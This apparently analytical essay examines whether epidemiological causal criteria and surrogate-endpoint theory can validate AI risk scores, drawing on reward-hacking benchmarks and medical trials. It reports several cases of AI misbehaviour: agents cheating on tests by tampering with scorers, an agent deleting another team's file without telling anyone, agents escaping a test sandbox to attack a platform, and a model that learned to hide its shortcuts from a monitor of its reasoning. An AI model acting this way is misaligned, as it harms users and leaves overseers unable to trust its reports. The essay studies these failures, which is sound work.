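# Can observational causal criteria validate that an AI risk metric predicts real harm?

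## AI risk metrics and epidemiology's tests for causation

An AI risk metric is a score, drawn from tests of an AI system, that the metric's makers offer as a sign of how likely the system is to cause harm. Developers consider these scores when deciding whether to release a model, companies consider them when choosing one to deploy, and laws on advanced AI increasingly require the kind of testing that produces them. Hardly anyone has compared the scores with the harm that the same systems later caused in use. Epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, has long dealt with the similar problem of judging from records, without an experiment, whether one thing causes another. Its best-known guide is a list of nine considerations that the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill set out in 1965. The question is whether that list, and the related tools developed since, can show that an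 AI risk metric predicts real harm.

AI safety testing is expanding before its methods have settled. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were giving outside evaluators a larger role while questions remained about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wrote that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, which are standard tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but Cotra finds it hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game them.

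### Gray Swan's cheating scores

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security startup launched in early December 2026, is a public set of such metrics. It has 17 benchmarks, and Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. One benchmark measures reward hacking, which NIST, the US standards agency, describes as a model exploiting a loophole in its task to earn a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. The score is the share of runs in which an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, using software tools) cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. A higher score means more risk. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest score of the three, at 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

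According to Faisal, the scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. One agent, told to free up space in a store of software files several teams shared, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

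These figures are not enough to predict that deploying the second agent instead of the first would lead to nearly eighty times as many incidents, meaning recorded real events in which an AI system did harm or nearly did. An average over scenarios hides where the cheating happens. An agent that cheated in one run out of five in a single scenario, and never in the other 24, would score 0.8%, the same as an agent that cheated in 0.8% of runs everywhere. A customer whose work resembles that one scenario would see cheating much more often with the former. The estimates are also imprecise. Faisal gives an interval from 1.2% to 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%. The order of the models changes with the hazard, and Google's newest models were among the strongest on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

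Test conditions can also change a measured rate, sometimes from one end of the scale to the other. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told GPT-6 Astra that he was evaluating "your ability" to play chess and left a chess engine within its reach. Astra used the engine in all 20 attempts. When Hoang added a definition that confined "ability" to the model's own reasoning, it used the engine in none of 5. Some of the apparent cheating may therefore have come from loose wording. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of hacking exercises and found that anti-cheating instructions cut the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, though some models cheated more when told not to. In experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that agents that rarely cheated alone mostly did so after seeing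 a teammate cheat. When the teammate's cheating work had been accepted, 94% cheated too. Forecasting from a test score therefore requires knowing how closely the test's wording, instructions and teammate behavior match those in actual use.

Cheating by an AI agent does not always lead to harm. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 unverified reports from users whose agents misbehaved. It rates 40.7% of these as involving no real damage and 3.4% as involving irreversible or critical harm. People choose what to post, so the percentages are a poor guide to what agents do in general, but they do show that misbehaviour and harm are different quantities.

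The number of incidents also depends on how much a system is used, whether use is measured in sessions, users or miles driven. Suppose the agent that scored 0.8% carries out ten million tasks a month, the agent that scored 62.8% carries out a hundred thousand, and both cheat at work exactly as often as in the test. The first will cheat 80,000 times a month and the second 62,800 times. Someone who compared these counts without dividing by use would wrongly conclude that a higher score predicts less cheating.

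There are still reasons to expect some link. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, expresses the common inference that cheating when little is at stake is a warning about higher-stakes settings. Faisal cites Anthropic research published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. He also recalls that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. These are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but they don't provide the rate of harm for agents with a given score, which a forecast needs.

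### Smoking and lung cancer

In the middle of the twentieth century epidemiologists had a suspicion of their own and no way to test it by experiment, since nobody could assign people at random to smoke for decades. They compared people who had already made the choice. In retrospective inquiries they began with patients who had lung cancer and others who did not, and asked both about their past smoking. In prospective inquiries they recorded people's habits first and then waited to see who died of what. By 1964 an advisory committee to the US Surgeon General had found the association in 29 retrospective and 7 prospective inquiries, a tally that Hill, in *The Environment and Disease*, his 1965 address to the Royal Society of Medicine, used as his running example. The figures he quoted for doctors were these:

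| Cigarettes a day | Lung cancer deaths per 1,000 doctors per year | Rate ratio, compared with non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 1 |
| 1–14 | 0.57 | 8 |
| 15–24 | 1.39 | 20 |
| 25 or more | 2.27 | 32 |

The rate ratio is the rate in one group divided by the rate in another. Even in the heaviest-smoking group, the absolute risk was only about two deaths per thousand people each year. Hill thought absolute differences were the right way to count extra deaths, but ratios were far more informative about the cause. To explain away a ratio of 32, a critic would have to find some other feature of life so closely tied to smoking, and to the amount smoked, that it should be easy to detect. For coronary thrombosis, where the death rate in smokers was at most twice that in non-smokers, it was much easier to imagine such a feature, such as less exercise or a different diet.

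### Causes and their rivals

Hill said that he had neither the wish nor the skill to discuss the philosophy of causation. He held that the decisive question for preventive medicine was whether changing the suspected cause would change how often the undesirable event occurred. Later epidemiologists turned this into a definition, which *Assessing causality in epidemiology* (Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues, 2020) sets out informally. The effect of a suspected cause, or exposure, on a person is the difference between what happened to that person with the exposure and what would have happened without it, all else being equal. What would have happened without the exposure is called the counterfactual. For example, if someone takes a painkiller and their headache lifts within the hour, the effect of the pill is the difference between that hour and the same hour without the pill, which nobody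 can observe.

Researchers therefore compare groups, and the comparison is fair only if the groups would have had similar outcomes under the same exposure. Two problems commonly make the comparison unfair.

A confounder is a common cause of the exposure and the outcome, which can make them move together even if neither affects the other. Hot weather leads more people to buy ice cream and more people to swim, so ice cream sales can help predict drownings without causing them.

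In reverse causation, the outcome, or the expectation of it, changes the supposed cause. For example, rain is more likely in the afternoon when many commuters carry umbrellas in the morning. The umbrellas come first, but commuters carry them because they expect rain.

Shimonovich and colleagues illustrate confounding and reverse causation with a deliberately simplified example, the association between drinking alcohol and active tuberculosis. Drinking may weaken the immune system and so lead to the disease. But overcrowded housing could be a confounder, because it could both encourage drinking and spread tuberculosis. Causation could also run in reverse, since people who already have the disease, perhaps undiagnosed, may drink more because others shun them. If a survey measures drinking only after diagnosis, researchers cannot distinguish this reverse causation from an effect of drinking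 on the disease.

### Hill's nine viewpoints

Hill offered his list as a way to decide whether any rival explanation was as likely as cause and effect. He called its items viewpoints, though many later writers call them criteria.

1. Strength: the association is large. In the early twentieth century chimney sweeps still died of scrotal cancer some 200 times as often as workers without special exposure to tar or mineral oil.
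2. Consistency: different people find the association in different places, circumstances and times. Hill gave most weight to agreement between different methods, because repeating a flawed study in the same form repeats the flaw.
3. Specificity: the exposure goes with particular diseases in particular people and not with others. Among about a thousand nickel refiners in South Wales, 16 died of lung cancer over ten years where Hill expected one, and 11 died of cancer of the nasal sinuses where he expected a fraction of one. Deaths from causes other than cancer were close to normal.
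4. Temporality: the cause comes before the effect. Hill's phrase was "which is the cart and which the horse?", and his example was a diet that might lead to a disease or might be an early result of it.
5. Biological gradient, also known as dose-response: more exposure goes with more disease, as it did for the doctors who smoked.
6. Plausibility: existing biological knowledge offers some way for the cause to work. Hill would not insist on this, because that knowledge changes. A prize essayist of the nineteenth century had thought it ridiculous to blame typhus on vermin.
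7. Coherence: a causal reading does not seriously conflict with the known facts about the disease. Smoking and lung cancer, for instance, had both become more common over the previous generation.
8. Experiment: someone reduces or removes the exposure, and the disease becomes rarer. Hill thought that the strongest support of all might come from here.
9. Analogy: a similar cause already has a known effect of the same kind. After thalidomide and rubella, he would have accepted slighter evidence against another drug or another viral disease in pregnancy.

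Hill did not mean his list as a checklist. He said that none of the nine items could settle the matter for or against causation, and that none "can be required as a sine qua non". He made no exception for temporality. Later epidemiologists introduced the now common view that temporality alone is indispensable, which is hard to dispute because an effect cannot precede its cause. Some accounts now mistakenly attribute this exception to Hill, as Leija-Martinez, Ensaldo-Carrasco and colleagues (2026) do in *Causal Inference in Non-Allergic Asthma Associated with Obesity*. Their review is otherwise a fair picture of how researchers use the list today. They sorted three decades of evidence under the nine headings, judged that it satisfied all of them to varying degrees, and concluded that obesity very probably contributes to one form of asthma, though the evidence fell short of definitive proof.

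Hill's address ends with a passage on when to act on evidence, which readers of his list often skip. He thought that evidence should be judged on its merits, but that the amount needed before acting depends on the consequences of being wrong. Relatively slight evidence might justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, since little harm follows if the suspicion is wrong. Fair evidence might justify replacing an industrial oil. Very strong evidence would be needed to make people give up cigarettes or burn a fuel at home that they dislike.

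### Which viewpoints have held up

Shimonovich and colleagues re-examined the list using three newer approaches. Causal diagrams draw arrows from causes to effects, which helps reveal confounders. The "causal pie" treats an outcome as the product of several components that are sufficient together to cause it. GRADE is a widely used procedure for rating the certainty of a body of medical evidence. The researchers found that the approaches overlapped most with the list on strength, temporality, plausibility and experiment.

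Strength of association still counts as evidence, but only alongside an estimate of what unmeasured confounders could do, because confounding can produce a large association and a real cause can produce a small one. The ratio that measures strength is also smaller for the same exposure when other causes already make the outcome common. The temporality criterion stays the same, and a diagram helps researchers spot where reverse causation could enter. Plausibility becomes more useful once researchers draw the supposed mechanism, because others can then dispute each arrow. Experiment still ranks high, as it did for Hill, because random assignment makes the groups comparable, including in ways that nobody has measured. Some events outside researchers' control come close to doing the same.

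Their assessment of consistency is more mixed. Studies can agree because they share a bias, so agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Disagreement doesn't always count against causation, since an exposure can have different effects in different populations, but unexplained disagreement should lower confidence.

A biological gradient has little special value as evidence of causation, because confounding can easily create one. In an invented version of the tuberculosis case, drinking has no effect on the disease, which develops in 10% of people in overcrowded homes and 2% of everyone else, whether or not they drink. If 20% of non-drinkers, 50% of light drinkers and 80% of heavy drinkers live in overcrowded homes, the disease rates in the three groups are 3.6%, 6.0% and 8.4%. The rate rises evenly with drinking, but only because of housing. A real effect can also lack a gradient, as with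 allergens, which may have no effect below a threshold.

Specificity is rare, since most exposures have many effects and most diseases have many causes. Shimonovich and colleagues would replace it with negative controls, which are outcomes or exposures that share the suspected bias but have no causal link, such as head lice in the study of drinking. They found little clear use for coherence, which is hard to distinguish from plausibility, or for analogy, which may at most suggest which arrows to draw in a causal diagram.

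## What validating a risk metric could mean

Hill wrote his viewpoints for one kind of claim, that an exposure causes a disease. People who speak of validating an AI risk metric may mean a claim of that kind, or something weaker, or something a good deal stronger. Four claims need separating:

1. The score measures a real property of the system, such as a tendency to cheat. Psychologists call this construct validity.
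2. The score predicts incidents. This is predictive validity, provided that someone counts the incidents independently of the score.
3. The property causes incidents.
4. Lowering the score lowers the incident rate.

Each can be true while the next is false. A test might accurately measure how readily a model gives instructions for making explosives. If every company that deploys the model blocks such requests with a filter, the tendency is real but leads to no incidents, so the score doesn't predict harm.

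A barometer predicts storms without causing them, because an approaching low-pressure system both moves the needle and brings the wind. An AI risk score could likewise predict harm because the two share a cause. For example, a rushed developer might release a model that is curt with users and also give it faulty tools for handling files. Curtness would then predict lost files without causing the losses.

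Even when a property causes incidents, lowering a model's score on a test of that property may not reduce them. Suppose cheating leads to harm, and a developer trains its model on the scenarios in a cheating test. If the model stops cheating only in those scenarios, its score drops but its incident rate stays the same.

A later claim among the four can hold even when an earlier one fails. A test of "honesty" might actually measure how much a developer spends on quality control and still distinguish reliable models from unreliable ones. A dangerous property might also not show up in incident rates if companies put their strongest safeguards around the systems with the worst scores.

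### Who needs which claim

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) takes the view, common in educational testing, that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, although arguments about validity often treat it as something a test either has or lacks. A measurement supports an inference only together with further assumptions. Anyone who relies on a score should therefore state the inference, list the assumptions it needs, look for evidence on each, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports.

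Their simplest case uses the average score on a set of test items to estimate the average on fresh items from the same source. This requires three assumptions: the model's developers did not use the test items to build it, the items are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there are enough of them. For a cheating score, these assumptions would support the inference that the agent would cheat about as often in further scenarios of the same kind. Inferring how often it would cheat in people's actual work requires more than these assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka make a similar point about WeatherBench, a benchmark for global weather forecasts. Engineers can read its scores as a sign of progress in their methods. But a policymaker who uses the scores to choose a forecasting model needs them to reflect the consequences of the resulting decisions, and average accuracy may not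 reflect those.

An insurer setting premiums needs claim 2. If the forecast is right, the price is the same whether or not the score points to a cause. A buyer choosing between two agents needs a different claim, as an invented example shows.

Suppose agent A has a low risk score and agent B a high one. Careful customers, who check the work, have 1 incident per million tasks with either agent, and careless customers have 5. Careful customers account for 80% of A's tasks but only 20% of B's, perhaps because careful people read the scores. The incident rates are then 1.8 per million for A and 4.2 for B, a rate ratio of 2.3. An insurer who knows only which agent a customer uses would be right to charge B's customers more. But a buyer who switches from B to A won't have fewer incidents, because the agents are equally safe when used with the same care.

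The insurer's forecast can also fail when neither agent has changed. If B's maker attracts enough careful customers that they account for 80% of B's tasks, B's rate falls to 1.8 and the score no longer predicts incidents. The buyer therefore needs a stricter version of claim 2, in which the score predicts incidents when the way of working stays the same. Whether that version holds is already a causal question about the choice of agent, even if the buyer never learns which property of the agent is responsible.

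The claim a regulator needs depends on the rule. An order to publish scores can rest on claim 1, or on claim 2 if the public is meant to read the scores as forecasts. A ceiling on scores requires claim 4, because it gives developers a reason to lower their scores by whatever means is easiest. Insurers that offer lower premiums for lower scores create the same incentive, so they tend to need claim 4 too. A developer needs claim 3 to decide which fault to repair, and claim 4 to train a model against a score or report a falling score as progress in safety.

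### The argument from Hill's viewpoints

The case for using Hill's viewpoints to validate a metric can be set out in four steps:

1. Investigators can observe whether systems with higher scores have higher incident rates.
2. Hill's viewpoints show whether an observed association is causal.
3. If the association between a score and incidents is causal, the score is valid.
4. Investigators can therefore validate a score by applying the viewpoints to incident records.

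The first premise is a practical one, requiring counts of both incidents and use for the same systems. We can accept it for the sake of argument.

The second is stronger than Hill's own claim, since he offered the viewpoints only as an aid to judgement. It also overlooks a difference between a score and an exposure. The number of cigarettes a doctor smoked each day was close to being the exposure itself, but a cheating score of 62.8% does not itself cause incidents such as deleted files. If anything causes them, it is the tendency behind the score, so claim 1 has to be established before the viewpoints can support claim 3. The viewpoints do little to establish claim 1, because the association with incidents would look the same if the score had picked up some other dangerous property.

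The argument fails at its third premise. Claim 2 doesn't require causation, as the barometer shows, and causation isn't enough to establish it, because a real cause can be a minor one. If cheating accounts for one incident in a hundred, and systems differ widely in their other faults, then ranking the systems by cheating will poorly predict which has the most incidents.

Claim 2 has a more direct test. Investigators fix the scores in advance, then count later incidents per unit of use in systems that were not used to design the score. They then check whether forecasts that use the score are more accurate than forecasts that ignore it. Confounding does not undermine this test as long as the confounder's relationships to the score and to incidents stay the same.

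The viewpoints still have some bearing on prediction. Temporality matters because a score computed after the incidents can't forecast them. Consistency across developers and kinds of work gives some reason to expect that a forecast will hold in the next case. The best reason for a forecaster to care about causes is that conditions change. A shift in the mix of customers wiped out the association for agents A and B, but such a shift is less likely to do so if the tendency to cheat itself produces incidents.

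Claim 4 comes closest to the question Hill thought decisive, whether changing the cause would change how often the bad event occurs. But he had in mind experiments that removed the exposure, as when people stop smoking. Even if a study soundly establishes that the property causes harm, a developer under pressure to improve a score can change the score without removing the property, or remove the property in a way that does new damage.

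### Irregular heartbeats and sudden death

Medical researchers have faced this problem with surrogates, which are measurements used in place of the outcome of interest on the assumption that changing the measurement will change the outcome. Researchers use them because deaths accumulate slowly, while a blood test or heart tracing gives a result in weeks. An AI risk score that developers try to lower is also a surrogate.

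The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is a standard warning about them. Heart attack survivors often have premature heartbeats. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), these beats were a known risk factor for sudden death, but nobody knew whether treating them reduced the risk. Claim 2 was therefore established, while claim 4 was still open. The beats came before the deaths, and a disturbed rhythm could plausibly turn into a fatal one.

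The trial enrolled patients who had at least six premature beats an hour and few or no symptoms. Its investigators first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's premature beats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo. They stopped two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. After an average of ten months, according to NEJM Journal Watch, 63 of 755 patients on those drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%), a ratio of 2.4. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent, killed 43 of the treated patients and 16 of those on placebo.

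The trial showed that suppressing premature beats with these two drugs did not save lives, which no amount of evidence that the beats predicted death could have revealed. It did not settle whether the beats cause sudden death. They may, and the drugs may have done some other harm that outweighed the benefit of suppressing them. The investigators could not identify the mechanism.

### Prentice's criteria

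In 1989, the year of the preliminary report, the statistician Ross Prentice published a formal account of what a surrogate must do. *Informed decision-making*, a review of statistical methods in this field, quotes his definition. In plain words, a measurement is a surrogate if a valid test of whether a treatment affects the measurement is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events*, which asks whether the thickness of an artery wall can stand in for heart disease in trials of statins, breaks this down into four criteria:

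1. The treatment affects the true outcome.
2. The treatment affects the surrogate.
3. The true outcome depends on the surrogate.
4. Given the value of the surrogate, the true outcome no longer depends on the treatment.

The fourth criterion is P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S), where Z is the treatment, S is the surrogate and T is the true outcome. Two patients with the same value of S must face the same risk, even if only one was treated. The treatment then affects the true outcome only through the surrogate.

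The heart drugs met the first two criteria, although they increased deaths instead of reducing them. Earlier research on heart attack survivors supported the third. The drugs failed the fourth, because deaths would have fallen if their whole effect had come from reducing premature beats.

A surrogate can fail the fourth criterion less dramatically. In this invented example, a developer trains an agent to cheat less, and the treatment is that training:

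| Agent | Cheating score | Incidents per million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 40% | 40 |
| The same agent after the training | 10% | 30 |
| Another agent, which scored 10% without the training | 10% | 10 |

The training lowers both the score and the incident rate, and among agents without the training, a lower score goes with fewer incidents, so the first three criteria hold. The fourth fails because the two agents that score 10% have different incident rates. A prediction based on the untrained agents would be 30 fewer incidents per million tasks, three times the actual reduction of 10.

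The carotid study adds that a marker may meet the criteria for one treatment and fail them for another. Similarly, evidence about one way of lowering an AI risk score does not automatically apply to another. A developer that has linked falling scores to falling incidents under one training method would need to show the link again for a new method, or give a reason to expect the two methods to behave alike.

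Many statisticians find the fourth criterion too demanding. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard", and *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials*, a 2026 review, judges Prentice's definition sound but impractical for most trials. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* takes a similar view and describes a later approach, principal stratification, which compares what would happen to the same people with and without the treatment. Under this approach, the treatment must affect the outcome only in people whose surrogate it has also affected, and the surrogate must predict the outcome well.

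Some surrogates appear to pass. *Potential surrogate endpoints for overall survival in locoregionally advanced nasopharyngeal carcinoma* analysed a randomised trial in a cancer of the upper throat to test whether a patient's condition two or three years into the trial could stand in for survival at five years. One surrogate was survival without disease progression. After adjusting for this surrogate, the researchers found no statistically significant further effect of the treatment on five-year survival, and they concluded that the fourth criterion was satisfied.

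This offers only limited reassurance, for two reasons. First, a test may find no significant difference because the trial had too few patients to detect one, so a surrogate can pass the fourth criterion more easily in a small trial than in a large one. Second, the surrogate was very close to the outcome, since a patient who died within the first years counted as a failure on both. An AI risk score is much further from harm. A count of near misses in actual use would be a closer equivalent to the surrogate.

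The heart and cancer trials both randomly assigned patients to be treated or untreated, then compared the two groups. Ordinary incident records contain no such comparison. They can show that agents with lower scores have fewer incidents, which roughly matches the third criterion, but the fourth concerns what happens when someone lowers the score.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Google ran into an AI version of the surrogate problem by accident. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes its main figures.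 The run was small and did not feed into any production model.

During training, terms related to hacking became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention hacking less.

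As a rough calculation, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in a batch of tasks at the start, and that this number grew by 26%, as the telltale features did. Silent shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, and those with some mention in the reasoning would have fallen from 89 to 80. Someone who tracked only the hacking-related terms would have seen a 61% improvement while shortcuts became more common.

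At the start of the run, the model mentioned nearly nine in ten of its shortcuts, so its written reasoning was a fair measure of the behaviour. Claim 1 would have passed a test at that point. Training then lowered the measurement but left the behaviour in place, so claim 4 failed, and claim 1 weakened as the reasoning became less informative. The heart drugs failed differently. They did suppress the premature beats, but the patients died of something the measurement had missed, whereas the penalty in Google's run mostly changed how openly the model described its shortcuts.

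This was one small run with one comparison, and it measured shortcuts in training tasks rather than harm. It is still direct evidence that optimising a safety measurement can make it stop tracking the property it used to track. Dragan and Popa cited the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

### A proposal for "AI epidemiology"

*Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) is the fullest attempt to apply epidemiological methods to AI systems in use. It takes Hill's work on smoking as its precedent, because public health officials acted on the statistics decades before anyone understood the molecular mechanism. It similarly proposes looking for patterns in what AI systems recommend to professionals, without trying to explain what happens inside the models. The method is meant for institutions such as hospitals, banks and law firms, which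 have written policies, a body of evidence to check against, and staff who are accountable for the decisions.

Software would reduce each exchange between a professional and an AI system to eight fields:

- the mission, or what the expert asked for
- the conclusion, or what the system recommended
- the justification it gave
- the risk level, or how severe the harm would be if the conclusion were wrong
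- a policy alignment score, for agreement with the rules that apply
- an evidential alignment score, for how well the evidence supports the justification
- whether the expert overrode the recommendation
- the corrected version, if there was one

A second language model, which Tempest-Walters calls the judge, rates the risk level and the two alignment scores as high, medium or low. A high alignment score is good, unlike a high score on a risk metric.

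In one invented case, a bank employee asks whether to approve a mortgage. The system recommends rejection because the applicant has been employed only briefly. The judge finds that the recommendation fits the bank's policy but gives it a low evidential score, because short employment only weakly predicts default once income stability is considered. The employee overrides the recommendation and adds information, and the system changes its advice to conditional approval.

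The research programme has three stages. The first would establish that the judge scores consistently, and the second that its scores help experts and institutions spot weak outputs. Only the third would link the scores to later outcomes, using data that institutions already collect for other purposes. Tempest-Walters defends this order with the history of cholesterol testing. Early laboratory measurements were so inaccurate and inconsistent that researchers could not compare populations. A US Centers for Disease Control programme gave more than 500 laboratories a common reference method, and Tempest-Walters credits this standardisation with making reliable associations between cholesterol and heart disease possible.

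The cholesterol precedent supports measuring carefully first, since noise in a score weakens any association with outcomes, but it doesn't show that an association will turn up. Cholesterol laboratories could also standardise against the definite amount of cholesterol in a sample, which a better method can determine. The reference method for "policy alignment" is less clear. The proposal would use a panel of human experts who score the same outputs with the same rubric, but experts can share a mistaken policy.

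So far Tempest-Walters has reported one small demonstration. It used 19 fictional rheumatology cases from an earlier study, each with treatment plans from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a board of specialists, for 57 plans in all. The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every plan twice against the relevant European treatment guideline. The intraclass correlation between the two runs was 0.83 for policy alignment and 0.77 for evidential alignment. This measure equals 1 when the runs match perfectly and falls as the differences between runs grow relative to the differences between cases. Both figures exceed the proposal's threshold of 0.75. The correlation for risk level was only 0.16, even though the runs gave the same answer 88% of the time, because the judge put 52 of the 57 plans in the top category, leaving little variation between plans.

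Tempest-Walters states that reliability is not validity. A judge that made the same mistake every time would score a perfect 1 for agreement with itself. In the demonstration, for example, the judge rated the specialists' plans highest on policy, but on evidence it rated them below GPT-4's and level with GPT-3.5's. The specialists had justified their plans tersely and sometimes relied on evidence from outside the guideline, which the judge could not credit, so its scores consistently measured agreement with one document.

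The most detailed statistical test in the proposal has a similar limit. It uses about 500 exchanges in each of three professions to check whether the compressed fields predict the judge's alignment scores nearly as well as the full conversations do. Because the test predicts the judge's own scores, passing it would show that the compression loses little information but would not be evidence about harm.

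A deeper difficulty is that the instrument and the systems it measures are both language models, whereas a cholesterol assay is a different kind of thing from cholesterol. Tempest-Walters requires the judge to come from a different model family than the systems under assessment, which removes the most direct way a judge could favour its own outputs. It also gives the judge reference documents so that it relies less on what it learned in training. Tempest-Walters acknowledges that some dependence remains. Models from different companies may have learned the same error from similar text, and a judge that shares an error with the system it assesses will accept that error as correct. Repeating the scoring or adding similar judges would not reveal the problem.

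Loan defaults and patient outcomes could test whether the metric predicts real harm, because they do not depend on any model's judgment. Tempest-Walters calls the link to such outcomes the critical test and leaves it to future research. Finding that link would establish claim 2 for the institutions in the study, but it would not show that a bank could reduce defaults by training its system to score better with the judge.

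## What safety scores measure

An association between a score and harm is hard to interpret unless the score measures one stable thing. Researchers can check whether it does without incident records, by comparing the score with other scores.

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske described two ways to check a test by comparing it with other tests. A test has convergent validity if it agrees with other tests of the same property, and discriminant validity if it agrees less with tests of different properties. For example, two thermometers in the same pan of soup should give nearly the same reading, and neither reading should depend on the pan's weight. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents, lists both alongside criterion validity, which is a score's correlation with something outside the test. Predictive validity is one form of criterion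 validity.

Audits of AI benchmarks usually measure agreement between two tests by rank correlation. The correlation is 1 when the tests put the models in the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite, and about 0 when they are unrelated. Many benchmarks report a safety score, where higher means safer, whereas higher means riskier on a risk metric. Reversing a scale changes the sign of its correlations but not their size.

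### What the benchmarks cover

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They classified the benchmarks by hand and treat the counts as indicative. They found that 170 (81%) test only for risks that the designers had defined in advance, and 143 (68%) use single exchanges instead of longer conversations. For 166 (79%), the main or only result is a pass or fail rate. Only 36 distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

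A pass rate counts a rude reply and a usable poison recipe as one failure each. It also weights hazards by the number of test items, which may differ greatly from how often they come up in use. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying each failure rate by how common such requests are in real conversations. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 4.9% of hateful ones, a twofold difference. In a large collection of real chats, about 5 requests in 10,000 concerned self-harm and 14 in 10,000 were hateful. Multiplying gives about 1 unrefused self-harm request and 7 unrefused hateful ones per 100,000 requests, a sixfold difference. These rates still measure exposure to bad answers, not injuries.

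### Tests with the same label

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) report the largest check of agreement so far in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and sorted the benchmarks under eleven labels, four for capabilities such as reasoning and seven for safety properties such as refusal, bias and privacy. They then dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the best models from the median and four whose rankings depended on whether models put their answers in the right format, which left 48.

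Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models differently, while capability benchmarks with the same label ranked them alike. The average correlation between benchmarks sharing a label was 0.29 lower for safety than for capability, and many pairs labelled refusal, bias or safety detection had correlations near or below zero. Old, weak models don't explain the gap, because it was larger among newer models: 0.21 for those released before October 2024 and 0.38 for later ones.

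The capability tests had the opposite fault. A reasoning benchmark agreed with a knowledge benchmark about as well as with another reasoning benchmark, so the tests have convergent but not discriminant validity. They may all measure one general ability.

Some of the agreement among tests comes from how they are built. Desai and colleagues found that a shared answer format, such as multiple choice or free text graded by an AI model, predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared label did. The starkest case was bias benchmarks, where scores for racial bias and gender bias from the same benchmark had an average correlation 0.72 higher than scores for the same kind of bias from different benchmarks. Hill's viewpoint of consistency has the same weakness, since studies can also agree because they share a method.

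For agents, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, asked whether a company choosing a model could substitute one safety benchmark for another. They ran four benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, and 18 models completed three of the four. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. InjecAgent tests resistance to prompt injection through the output of an agent's tools. AgentHarm gives the agent harmful tasks with several steps and measures how much of each it completes. These are four of the 18 models, with higher numbers meaning safer:

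| Model | R-Judge: share of harmless records recognised | InjecAgent: share of attacks resisted | AgentHarm: 1 minus harmful work completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama-3.1-8B ranked first of the 18 models on AgentHarm and last on R-Judge. Across all 18, the correlation between scores on the two benchmarks was 0.02. Wang and colleagues had earlier tested seven models and found a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between refusing harmful work and recognising harmless work but disappeared in the larger group. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

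One pair of tests did agree, with a correlation of 0.72 between their scores after adjustment for general knowledge. They were AgentHarm and a separate test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. The uncertainty is wide (0.17 to 0.97), but both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so they ought to agree. R-Judge and InjecAgent measure other behaviour, and Wang and colleagues do not count those tests' disagreement with AgentHarm against any of the three. The disagreement does mean that no single score can be treated as a measure of an agent's overall safety.

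### Inside a single benchmark

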